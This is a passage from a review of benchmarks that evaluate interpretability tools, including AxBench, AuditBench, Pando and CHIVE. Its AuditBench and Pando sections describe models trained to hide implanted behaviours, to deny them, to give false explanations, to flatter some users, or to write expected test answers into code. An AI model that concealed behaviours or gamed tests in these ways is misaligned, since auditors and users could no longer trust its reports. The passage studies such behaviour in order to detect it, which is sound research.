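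AxBench uses 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. For methods that need training data, GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing the concept and the Gemma model generated texts without it, giving 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included difficult negative examples, which use a related word in another sense.

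For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" whatever the user asks.

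Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. At detection, one of the best methods was *difference-in-means*, which subtracts the average internal vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means on both tests. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. It was the only method working on internal vectors that could compete with prompting and fine-tuning at steering.

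In this comparison, the simpler methods get labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE depends on an automatically generated description of a feature it learned without labels. People often use SAEs this way, so the result matters in practice. But an SAE that has a suitable feature may still score poorly because the description of it was wrong.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this possibility in *Steering LLMs?* by replacing the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. If a feature is active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", it gets that label. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. They then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags and chose a steering strength for each. With these features, SAEs came close to AxBench's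 result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting.

This is good evidence that some SAE features can steer a model well, and that bad labels explain part of AxBench's result. It doesn't overturn that result, because Wu and colleagues started with a concept and tested the feature that was supposed to match it, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which they had found good features. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find it among the 50. The LoRA score also comes from AxBench's concepts, which may be harder to steer towards than "baseball".

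AxBench's result could also be explained by its SAEs having too high an L0. Wang and others found that interpretable features steer better, especially in sparser SAEs. But Jørgensen and Hansen found usable features at both high and low L0, so L0 probably matters less than the choice of features.

Jørgensen and Hansen also call the comparison with prompting unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection limits what AxBench shows about explanations, though it doesn't make SAEs more useful to someone who only wants an answer about baseball. A prompt can make a model write about baseball without revealing how the model represents it, so losing to a prompt is weak evidence that a feature is meaningless. Losing to difference-in-means at detection is stronger evidence against SAEs, because that method also finds a direction inside the model and needs only a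 small set of labelled examples.

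## Implanted behaviours in AuditBench and Pando

Interpretability tools can also help someone find out that a model behaves badly. To measure how well a tool does this, researchers train models, called *model organisms*, to have a known bad behaviour. The explanation here is a statement about the whole model, such as "it subtly favours Russia when it discusses foreign policy". The evaluation type is usefulness in a task, because the score depends on how much a tool helps an investigator find or predict the behaviour.

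In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, and three of four teams of human researchers found it. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so AuditBench and Pando use language models as investigators.

### How AuditBench judges a tool

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a particular context. For example, a model with "Contextual Optimism" gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

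AuditBench has four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total. Half learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it and half from documents that describe it. A second round of training taught the models not to admit the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or KTO, a stronger method that also penalises confessions. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this round and about 2% after KTO.

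The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and it has an extra tool in every configuration except the default. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigation 16 times for every combination of model and tool. With ten guesses, an agent could succeed by listing flattery and other common faults without any evidence, so a tool's score needs to be compared with that of the default agent, which also gets ten guesses.

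The 12 tools are of three kinds:

- *Prompting tools* let the agent make the model continue raw text (text completion), write the user's next message (user sampling), or begin its answer with given words (prefilling). Another tool supplies conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program.
- *Scaffolded tools* are versions of text completion, user sampling and prefilling in which another model writes 20 or 100 prompts at once, and the agent receives all the results.
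- *Internal tools* read or change the model's activations. They include SAE features, the *logit lens*, which turns vectors from a middle layer into predicted tokens, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two more tools add a direction to the activations to make the model more honest or more likely to confess.

### Which tools help

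| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (default agent) | 35.5% |
| Same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools did best, but the comparison favours them somewhat. The limit of 25,000 tokens doesn't include tool outputs, so a single call can give the agent 100 more answers from the model that don't count towards the limit.

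Their lead also depends on the training method. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 87% of the time on models trained on documents with SFT, and 83% with KTO. Each of the four groups has the same number of models, so the average success rate on models trained on conversations must be about 31%. Models trained on documents may reproduce parts of them when they continue raw text, which wouldn't help reveal behaviour that a model had learned in another way.

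Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest group, the models trained on documents with SFT, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best of these tools. On the models trained on conversations with SFT, internal tools made almost no difference, and on both KTO groups they lowered the success rate by about four points. On the hardest group, the models trained on conversations with KTO, no tool of any kind beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points.

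Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case in which SAE features clearly helped. The model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the default agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. The agent succeeded in eight runs when given a list of active features, including some about AI governance. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. However, this model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools, so the example may be unusually favourable.

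### Why agents miss useful evidence

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it had Petri's conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as the default agent and often pursued Petri's hypotheses instead. In another case, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed that the model was writing the expected test answers into its programs.

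A low score may therefore mean that the tool is bad or that the agent used it badly. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

A newer tool is an add-on that makes a model report its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on to work on all of them. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best internal tool. But scaffolded text completion reaches 58% in the current AuditBench results, so the add-on's lead may be much smaller than it first seemed. *WaXup* (2026) reports further improvements from a similar method on AuditBench's smaller Qwen models.

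The add-on was also worse at reporting behaviours that the original model had before the add-on's training. The share of answers that reported them fell from 22% to 8% for one behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another. This matters because developers also want to find behaviours that arose in ordinary training, when they have no earlier copy of the model without those behaviours.

### How Pando controls a model's explanations

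When an internal tool helps an agent, it may have revealed something that questioning could not, or it may just have led the agent to ask better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *elicitation confounder*. The benchmark gives every investigator the same questions and controls what the model's own explanations reveal.

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each input lists ten fields, such as the car's colour and horsepower. The correct decision comes from a random *decision tree*, a series of tests on one to four of these fields. For example, a model might violate the policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

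The models come in three versions:

- The *truthful* version learns to follow its decision with the real reasons.
- The *false* version learns to give reasons from a different tree that uses none of the same fields. The model in the example might cite the user's authorisation and trust score.
- The *no-explanation* version learns only to answer yes or no.

The investigator sees ten random inputs with the model's decisions, and usually one kind of extra information about the same inputs. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from this, and GPT-4.1 uses the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. The score is the share of these decisions that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. Because the ten inputs are fixed, a tool cannot gain an advantage by suggesting better questions.

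Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the ten decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best possible accuracy with the given information, then:

0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

*I* is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision when everything else is already known. If the model has truthfully explained its whole rule, *I* is zero even for a perfect internal tool. A tool can help more when the explanation is missing or false.

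### Results with and without truthful explanations

The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
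| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Truthful explanations improved predictions most, while false ones made them worse than no explanation. The benefit of truthful explanations may be larger than measured, because the investigator saw only ten tokens of each explanation, too few to name several fields and thresholds. Of the internal tools, only gradients and RelP, a related method that passes relevance scores back through the network, clearly helped. Both score each field by its influence on the decision.

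The advantage was greater for identifying the right fields. Without explanations, RelP raised the F1 score on this task from 61.6% to 78.4%. But knowing the fields isn't enough to predict decisions, because a tree with four fields has 15 tests, each of which can have its own threshold. On such trees, RelP reached only 60.8% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the ten decisions alone.

To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to fields in the car task. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient scores, but only 2% in the logit lens scores. 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores was explained by which field was being scored. The logit lens could therefore show that the model was processing "colour" without showing whether colour affected the decision.

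Pando's design has two weaknesses as a test of what internal tools add. First, the formula compares an explanation alone with the same explanation plus a tool, but in the experiments the investigators with internal tools did not see the model's explanation. The results therefore don't show how much RelP would add to a truthful explanation. Second, the formula assumes the best possible use of the information, which GPT-5.1 did not achieve. A simple program that assumes the rule is a decision tree scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% from the ten decisions alone, nearly matching RelP when explanations were false. Some of RelP's advantage may come from helping GPT-5.1 interpret the decisions it already has.

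### The same behaviour trained in different ways

AuditBench and Pando both assume that an implanted behaviour resembles one that a model might acquire naturally. But training on a narrow set of examples can leave unusual traces in a model's activations, which could make tools that examine the model's internals look better than they are.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) implanted the same behaviour with different training methods. They trained 61 models with about 1 billion parameters to believe false facts about baking cakes, prefer Italian food or mention submarines in military contexts. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the behaviour appeared about equally often on relevant prompts, usually within six percentage points. If a tool then succeeds more on some models in a group than on others, the cause should be something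 other than how often the behaviour appears.

The training methods included fine-tuning on conversations or documents and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the most realistic version, Szablewski and colleagues put the behaviour into the data the model's original developers had used for DPO. They also trained 96 *distilled* models on answers from the other models or from models prompted to show the behaviour.

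The tools' success varied greatly with the training method. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of cases on average for the 61 models, but in only 16.3% for models distilled from them and 10.8% for models with realistic DPO training. Mixing in unrelated data, a common way to make training less narrow, had no consistent effect. It lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data hardly mattered for the cake models, so the differences between methods are probably not due to chance.

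The best training method for one tool or behaviour was often not the best for another. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should use several training methods, include distilled models, and match the strength of the behaviour across models. AuditBench uses four kinds of training but does not match behaviour strength, so its document-trained models may be easier to audit partly because their behaviour is stronger.

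AuditBench and Pando provide strong evidence for small models and harmless behaviours, but they don't show how well the tools would work on large models. They also don't show that the models that are harder to interpret are the realistic ones, since a model trained on another model's answers may be hard to interpret without resembling one that became deceptive in ordinary training.

### Three criteria for a valid test model

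Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking a test model against the original model it came from. They use three criteria:

- *Behaviour.* The model shows the behaviour when the trigger is present but not when it is removed.
- *General ability.* The model keeps the original's knowledge and chat quality, which they measure with two standard benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench.
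- *Naturalness.* A judge cannot distinguish the model's written reasoning from the original's, and the difference between the two models' activations does not reveal the implanted behaviour.

They applied these to 80 Pando models without explanation training. Chat quality was 86% of the original model's, but the naturalness of written reasoning was only 47%. A model trained to output a single word may give no reasons when asked, so Pando's comparison could make questioning look less useful in the no-explanation condition than it would be with an ordinary model.

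Retraining the 80 models with DPO restored much of the lost ability and naturalness. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. It also did better on models with more knowledge among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' study (a rank correlation of 0.76).

Activation oracles did worse on Szablewski and colleagues' more realistic models, but the logit lens did better on the models closest to the original, so realistic models may not always be harder to interpret. Damage from training can apparently make a behaviour either easier or harder to find, depending on the tool.

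Wang and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) with medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 of them. The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, revealed more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For a gender bias, it revealed less in models with better chat quality (−0.40).

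Wang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that their criteria predict how easily an auditor can find a behaviour, though they acknowledge that the relationship is only a correlation. Its direction also differs between biases, so a poor score on the criteria doesn't show whether a benchmark overestimates or underestimates a tool. The criteria are more convincing as a minimum standard, since a model that can no longer hold a normal conversation is a poor substitute for one that people use.

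Their practical advice is to prefer DPO to supervised fine-tuning, avoid mixing in general chat data without a specific reason, and move the finished model part of the way back to the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

In one model with an age bias, a *q* of 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while a *q* of 0.6 or less made it too weak. Lowering *q* also brought the model's medical accuracy and written reasoning closer to those of the original model.

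### Predicting behaviour that nobody implanted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) avoids the problem of realism by using behaviours that models already have. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause.

For example, when Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) was asked to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, it gave the wrong range for the function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only one of 30, so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

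The benchmark turns these experiments into claims such as "renaming the parameters would change the answer". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. As in other simulatability tests, the tool's score is how much better the predictor does with the tool than without it.

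Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, SAE features and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary text. None of them improved predictions for Gemma 3 or Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters). The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after another model had tried overnight to improve the prompts and settings.

The predictors did use the tools, but unhelpful or misleading outputs offset the resulting improvements. The outputs often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely explained how the two were related. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims that turned out to be true. The logit lens had a similar weakness in Pando.

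Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 to predict the effects of edits, either on their own behaviour or on the other model's. A model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model did, so they found no evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for models' own explanations, but they did not train the models in this way.

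### Comparing the rankings

| Tool | AuditBench (implanted) | Pando (implanted) | CHIVE (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracles | Among the best internal tools, but only on some models | not tested | No gain |
| SAE features | Little gain | No gain | No gain |
| Logit lens | Little gain | No gain | not tested |
| Gradients and RelP | not tested | Small gain | not tested |
| Steering | Helps or harms, depending on the direction | not tested | excluded |

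SAE features are the only tool in all three benchmarks, and they did poorly in each. Activation oracles helped with some implanted behaviours but not with natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training makes a behaviour stand out, because the activations contain a topic that the prompt doesn't mention. In the `randomNum` example, the cause is already in the prompt, so the predictor learns little from finding "max" and "min" in the activations.

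This explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks differ in too many ways to confirm it. An AuditBench agent has to come up with its own hypothesis about the hidden behaviour, while a CHIVE predictor already has a hypothesis and only has to judge it. A tool might be good at suggesting hypotheses but poor at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this because Opus could guess the causes from the behaviour alone in four published successes of the natural-language autoencoder, but four cases are weak evidence. The CHIVE predictor is also much stronger than AuditBench's agent and may need less help.

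CHIVE also leaves out the types of tool that did best elsewhere. Its predictors cannot send new prompts or change activations, since either could come close to running the experiment whose result they must predict. This rule excludes AuditBench's scaffolded tools. It would allow gradients, which only read from the model, but Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that interpret activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites their study as evidence that current mechanistic tools bring agents no clear gains. Three tools are too few to support such a broad conclusion, especially since gradients helped in Pando.

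A fairer comparison would test the same predictor on natural and implanted behaviours, using claims of the same form. For a model with Contextual Optimism, the claim could be that removing the user's connection to Anthropic would make the model's feedback more critical. If activation oracles helped with this claim but not with the one about `randomNum`, the difference would more likely be due to how the behaviours arose.

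## What the nine cases share and where they differ

The table places the main resources from the nine cases on the two axes. A model counts as built if researchers constructed it to have a known mechanism, fine-tuned if they trained an existing model for a task or behaviour, and ordinary if they used it much as its developers released it. The weights column shows only whether the test itself needs access to the weights. An explanation method may need them even when the test does not, as gradient methods do on ERASER.

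| Resource | Granularity | Evaluation type | Reference | Object scored | Weights needed | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | Input words | Human agreement, intervention | Marked evidence; prediction for the full text | Method | No | Fine-tuned |
| ICE | Input words | Intervention | Prediction for the full text | Method | No | Ordinary |
| CEBaB | Concept | Intervention | Effect of a human edit on the output | Method | No | Fine-tuned |
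| LIBERTy | Concept | Intervention | Effect of a generated counterfactual on the output | Method | No | Fine-tuned and ordinary |
| Causal Diagnosticity | Written text | Recovery of a known answer | Fact edited into the model | Metric | Only for MEMIT | Ordinary, with edited facts |
| FaithCoT-Bench | Written text | Human agreement | Experts' labels | Detector | No | Ordinary |
| Mayne and colleagues' test | Written text | Prediction of behaviour | Answers to related inputs | A model's own explanations | No | Ordinary |
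| Tracr, TracrBench | Component | Recovery of a known answer | Compiled program | Method | Yes | Built |
| InterpBench | Component | Recovery of a known answer | Circuit fixed in training | Method | Yes | Built |
| MIB, circuits | Component | Intervention | Full model's preference for the right answer | Method | Yes | Ordinary |
| RAVEL | Causal variable | Intervention | One attribute changed, the others kept | Method | Yes | Ordinary |
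| MIB, causal variables | Causal variable | Intervention | Output of a proposed algorithm | Method | Yes | Ordinary |
| SAEBench | Feature | Several, mainly intervention | Differs by metric | Dictionary | Yes | Ordinary |
| SynthSAEBench | Feature | Recovery of a known answer | True feature directions | Dictionary | No model | Artificial vectors |
| AuditBench | Whole-model behaviour | Usefulness in a task | Implanted behaviour | Tool | Depends on the tool | Fine-tuned |
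| Pando | Whole-model behaviour | Usefulness in a task | Decisions on new inputs | Tool | Depends on the tool | Fine-tuned |

### Well-covered and nearly empty combinations

The nine cases cover intervention better than any other type of evaluation, with tests for words, concepts, components, causal variables and features. Written text is an exception. Early answering and similar metrics intervene on it, but Causal Diagnosticity and FaithCoT-Bench test those metrics rather than using them to test the text.

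Known answers are available for components, features, written text and implanted behaviours. They are rare for input words, where the main examples are small experiments such as the film reviews with altered articles, and almost absent for causal variables. RAVEL and MIB use ordinary models, so a low score may mean that the model doesn't have the variable. InterpBench's networks could solve this problem, because their training ties each step of an algorithm to a component. Running distributed alignment search on them would show whether the method finds variables that are known to be there.

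Benchmarks for written explanations often test whether the explanation helps predict the model's behaviour. No benchmark in the table tests whether a circuit helps people make such predictions, although Wang and colleagues correctly predicted from their circuit that a second "Mary" would mislead GPT-2 small.

In most tests of usefulness, the users are language models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate because the researchers checked only 25 of Gemini's answers and agreed with 88% of them. Many of the papers are also about images. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's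 quality was a problem.

The benchmarks' coverage also doesn't match the explanations that people outside the field use. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) analysed about 2,000 papers that use or discuss explanations of language models. Papers from other disciplines rarely explained internal components, and nearly half of them used written explanations. Most of the tests with known answers are for components and features, so they are little help to a doctor or social scientist who reads a model's written reasons.

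### What each axis decides

The granularity of explanations determines which methods a benchmark can compare and how it matches the size of their explanations. When explanations consist of words, the same number of words is deleted from each text. When they are circuits, MIB converts them all to connections, which can disadvantage a method that selects whole attention heads.

If each head's queries, keys and values count as three separate inputs, each layer of GPT-2 small has 36 attention inputs and one MLP input. A head in the first layer therefore has 409 outgoing connections: 11 × 37 to later layers, one to its own layer's MLP and one to the output. That is 1.3% of the model's 32,491 connections, so this head cannot be in any MIB circuit with 1% or less of the connections. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing connections.

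What it means for a method to score best depends on the type of evaluation. The best score on token F1 shows agreement with annotators, the best CMD shows that circuits behave like the full model, and the best score on InterpBench shows that a method finds the right connections. A method can do well on one type and poorly on another. Exact edge patching, for example, had the best CMD for GPT-2 small but scored below random on MIB's known circuit. Two tests of the same type can also disagree if their references differ, as happened with generated counterfactuals on CEBaB and LIBERTy.

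### The VXAI review's three dimensions

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, provide a much broader classification. They reviewed ways to evaluate explanations without human participants, for all kinds of AI models. They found 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and combined these into 41 groups. Their scheme has three dimensions:

- *Desiderata* are the qualities a metric measures: parsimony, plausibility, coverage (whether every output gets an explanation), fidelity, continuity (whether similar cases get similar explanations), consistency over repeated runs, and efficiency.
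- *Explanation type* is feature attribution, concept, example, a simpler surrogate model, or natural language.
- *Contextuality* is how far the test depends on or interferes with the model and data. The five levels range from examining only the explanation to requiring a specially prepared dataset or model.

By this scheme, ERASER's comprehensiveness measures the fidelity of feature attributions by changing the input, which is the third level. The two-axis ordering describes it in much the same way. But the review's five explanation types include no separate category for circuits or causal variables, so the review is less useful for comparing MIB with InterpBench.

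The two orderings also differ on what counts as the right answer. The review's largest group, with 119 publications, covers tests against a "ground truth" dataset, including both human annotations and artificial data. The two-axis ordering separates these tests into human agreement and recovery of a known answer. The separation matters because a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly can fail a test of human agreement but pass a test of recovery. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge this problem with human annotations, but their categories don't reflect it.

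Their scheme is better at showing what the nine cases leave out. For example, MIB's scores don't measure efficiency or consistency. Contextuality is also useful to someone whose model is already deployed, because they can usually change its inputs but not retrain it.

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues includes only two groups of metrics that published work has applied to natural-language explanations, compared with 25 for feature attributions. It classifies metrics without testing them, so it can help someone find a metric but not decide whether to trust it.

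### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, Bennett and others put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanation methods have a similar problem. It collects reports that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so an explanation that describes a learned mechanism in it must be wrong.

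The proposed remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on *B* randomised copies. The *p*-value is then:

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

If 4 of 100 copies do at least as well, *p* is 5/101, or about 0.05. Even 20 copies can give a significant result, because the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT. Probes for positive or negative sentiment beat random guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words they receive, so a probe can beat random guessing even if the network hasn't computed anything useful.

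How much to randomise depends on the claim. In a test of whether a small Pythia model represents the locations of places, the experimenters kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. By the last layers, the trained model did clearly better than the partly randomised copies, which is evidence that its later layers add information about location.

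The paper considers beating random networks a weak test, because a trained network may still have several explanations that fit equally well. In its example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either component alone still gives the right output when the other is set to zero. A circuit test that removes everything outside the circuit therefore gives perfect scores to A alone, B alone and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, since they are interchangeable.

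Intervening on one component shows which circuit is correct. If the input is 0 and an experimenter sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts every such result correctly. The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are a less tidy example of the same redundancy. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it.

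The argument about random networks is strongest against claims that a model has learned something, and weaker against explanations in general. If an explanation scores high on a random network, the score isn't evidence of learning. The explanation may still be true, because a random network responds more to some words than to others, and a highlight can correctly show which ones.

### Which cases have a baseline and an upper bound

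| Case | Random or uninformative baseline | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER and ICE | Random word scores or random sets of words | Perfect agreement or a 100% win rate; none known for ERASER's deletion scores |
| CEBaB and LIBERTy | Random matching on CEBaB; none published for LIBERTy | Zero error |
| Causal Diagnosticity and FaithCoT-Bench | 0.5 without ties; random guessing | 1, but with uncertain labels |
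| Mayne and colleagues' test | No explanation, or another model's | 100% of the possible gain |
| Tracr and InterpBench | AUROC of 0.5 | The known circuit |
| MIB, circuits | Random scores, averaged over three runs | 0 for CMD; none for CPR |
| RAVEL and MIB, causal variables | Whole vector; no published result for an intervention without effect | 100%, if the model has the variable |
| SAEBench and SynthSAEBench | SAEs from a random model; damaged SAEs | The true features, on artificial data only |
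| AuditBench and Pando | Agent without the tool; ten decisions alone | 100% |

Every case has a baseline, although LIBERTy's has to come from reasoning about chance. Most of the upper bounds are only the highest values a formula allows, and nobody has shown that an explanation can reach them. Mueller and colleagues trained their network with a known circuit partly because they couldn't tell what the best and worst possible CPR and CMD scores would be in a realistic model. An upper bound can also be used to test the metric, as when an SAE made from the true features did not get the highest SCR score.

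Few of the cases include a model with random weights. SAEBench includes a random version of one Pythia model. CausalGym tested linear searches for causal variables on random models, and Sutter and colleagues tested non-linear ones. MIB's circuit score is hard to use with a random model, because it divides by the model's preference for the right answer, which is then close to zero. InterpBench doesn't have this problem, because AUROC depends only on a ranking.

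### Choosing tests for a new method

A team that wants to claim its method for scoring attention heads beats attribution patching first has to choose which version to compare against. NAP is a closer match than EAP because, like the team's method, it scores whole components. But NAP did worse than random scores on MIB's known circuit, so the team should also include NAP-IG and exact patching of each head.

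MIB's test also replaces any MLPs left out of the circuit, which is a complication because the new method doesn't score MLPs. Keeping all of them in GPT-2 small would use 2,454 connections, or 7.6% of the total, which exceeds the limit for six of MIB's ten circuit sizes. The simplest fair solution is to include the same MLPs in every method's circuits at a given size. The team would then have to rerun NAP and NAP-IG, because the published scores for both come from circuits with different MLPs.

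A sensible order for the tests is:

1. *InterpBench.* The team runs all the methods on the networks whose circuits contain attention heads, since many have only MLPs. It calculates AUROC over heads and compares the methods network by network. A win would support the claim that the method finds the right heads more reliably in small networks trained for one task. If exact patching beats NAP by as much as the new method does, the networks' small gradients are a likely reason for the win.
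2. *Random copies of the same networks.* The team randomises the weights but keeps the old circuit as the reference. AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays high, the method may be favouring certain layers regardless of what the heads do, and the team can't present the first result as evidence of finding a mechanism.
3. *MIB's circuit track.* The team adjusts its method on the public data and uses the private test set only at the end. A better CMD would support the claim that the chosen heads preserve more of the model's behaviour than NAP's, on those tasks and models. A better CPR alone would support less, because a circuit can raise it by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. Neither would show that these are the heads the model actually uses.
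4. *Resampled data.* The team repeats the selection on resampled examples, 100 times if it follows Méloux and colleagues. If the same heads keep appearing, it can name them as a finding about the model. Otherwise, its claim should be about the method's average performance.

If the new method wins on InterpBench but not on MIB, its advantage may be limited to small artificial networks. If it wins only on MIB, the team can claim that it preserves behaviour better, but not that it recovers the mechanism better. The team can claim that it beats attribution patching in general only if it also beats EAP and EAP-IG on MIB, despite the disadvantage of including whole heads.

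Most of the other resources cannot test the claim. ERASER needs scores for words, LIBERTy needs estimated effects of concepts, and RAVEL tests what a given part of a vector contains, and a ranking of heads doesn't specify that. The team could give its method to an AuditBench agent as a tool, but a higher success rate would only show that the scores help that agent find implanted behaviours. To compare the method's usefulness with that of attribution patching, the team would have to give a second agent NAP's scores in the same format.
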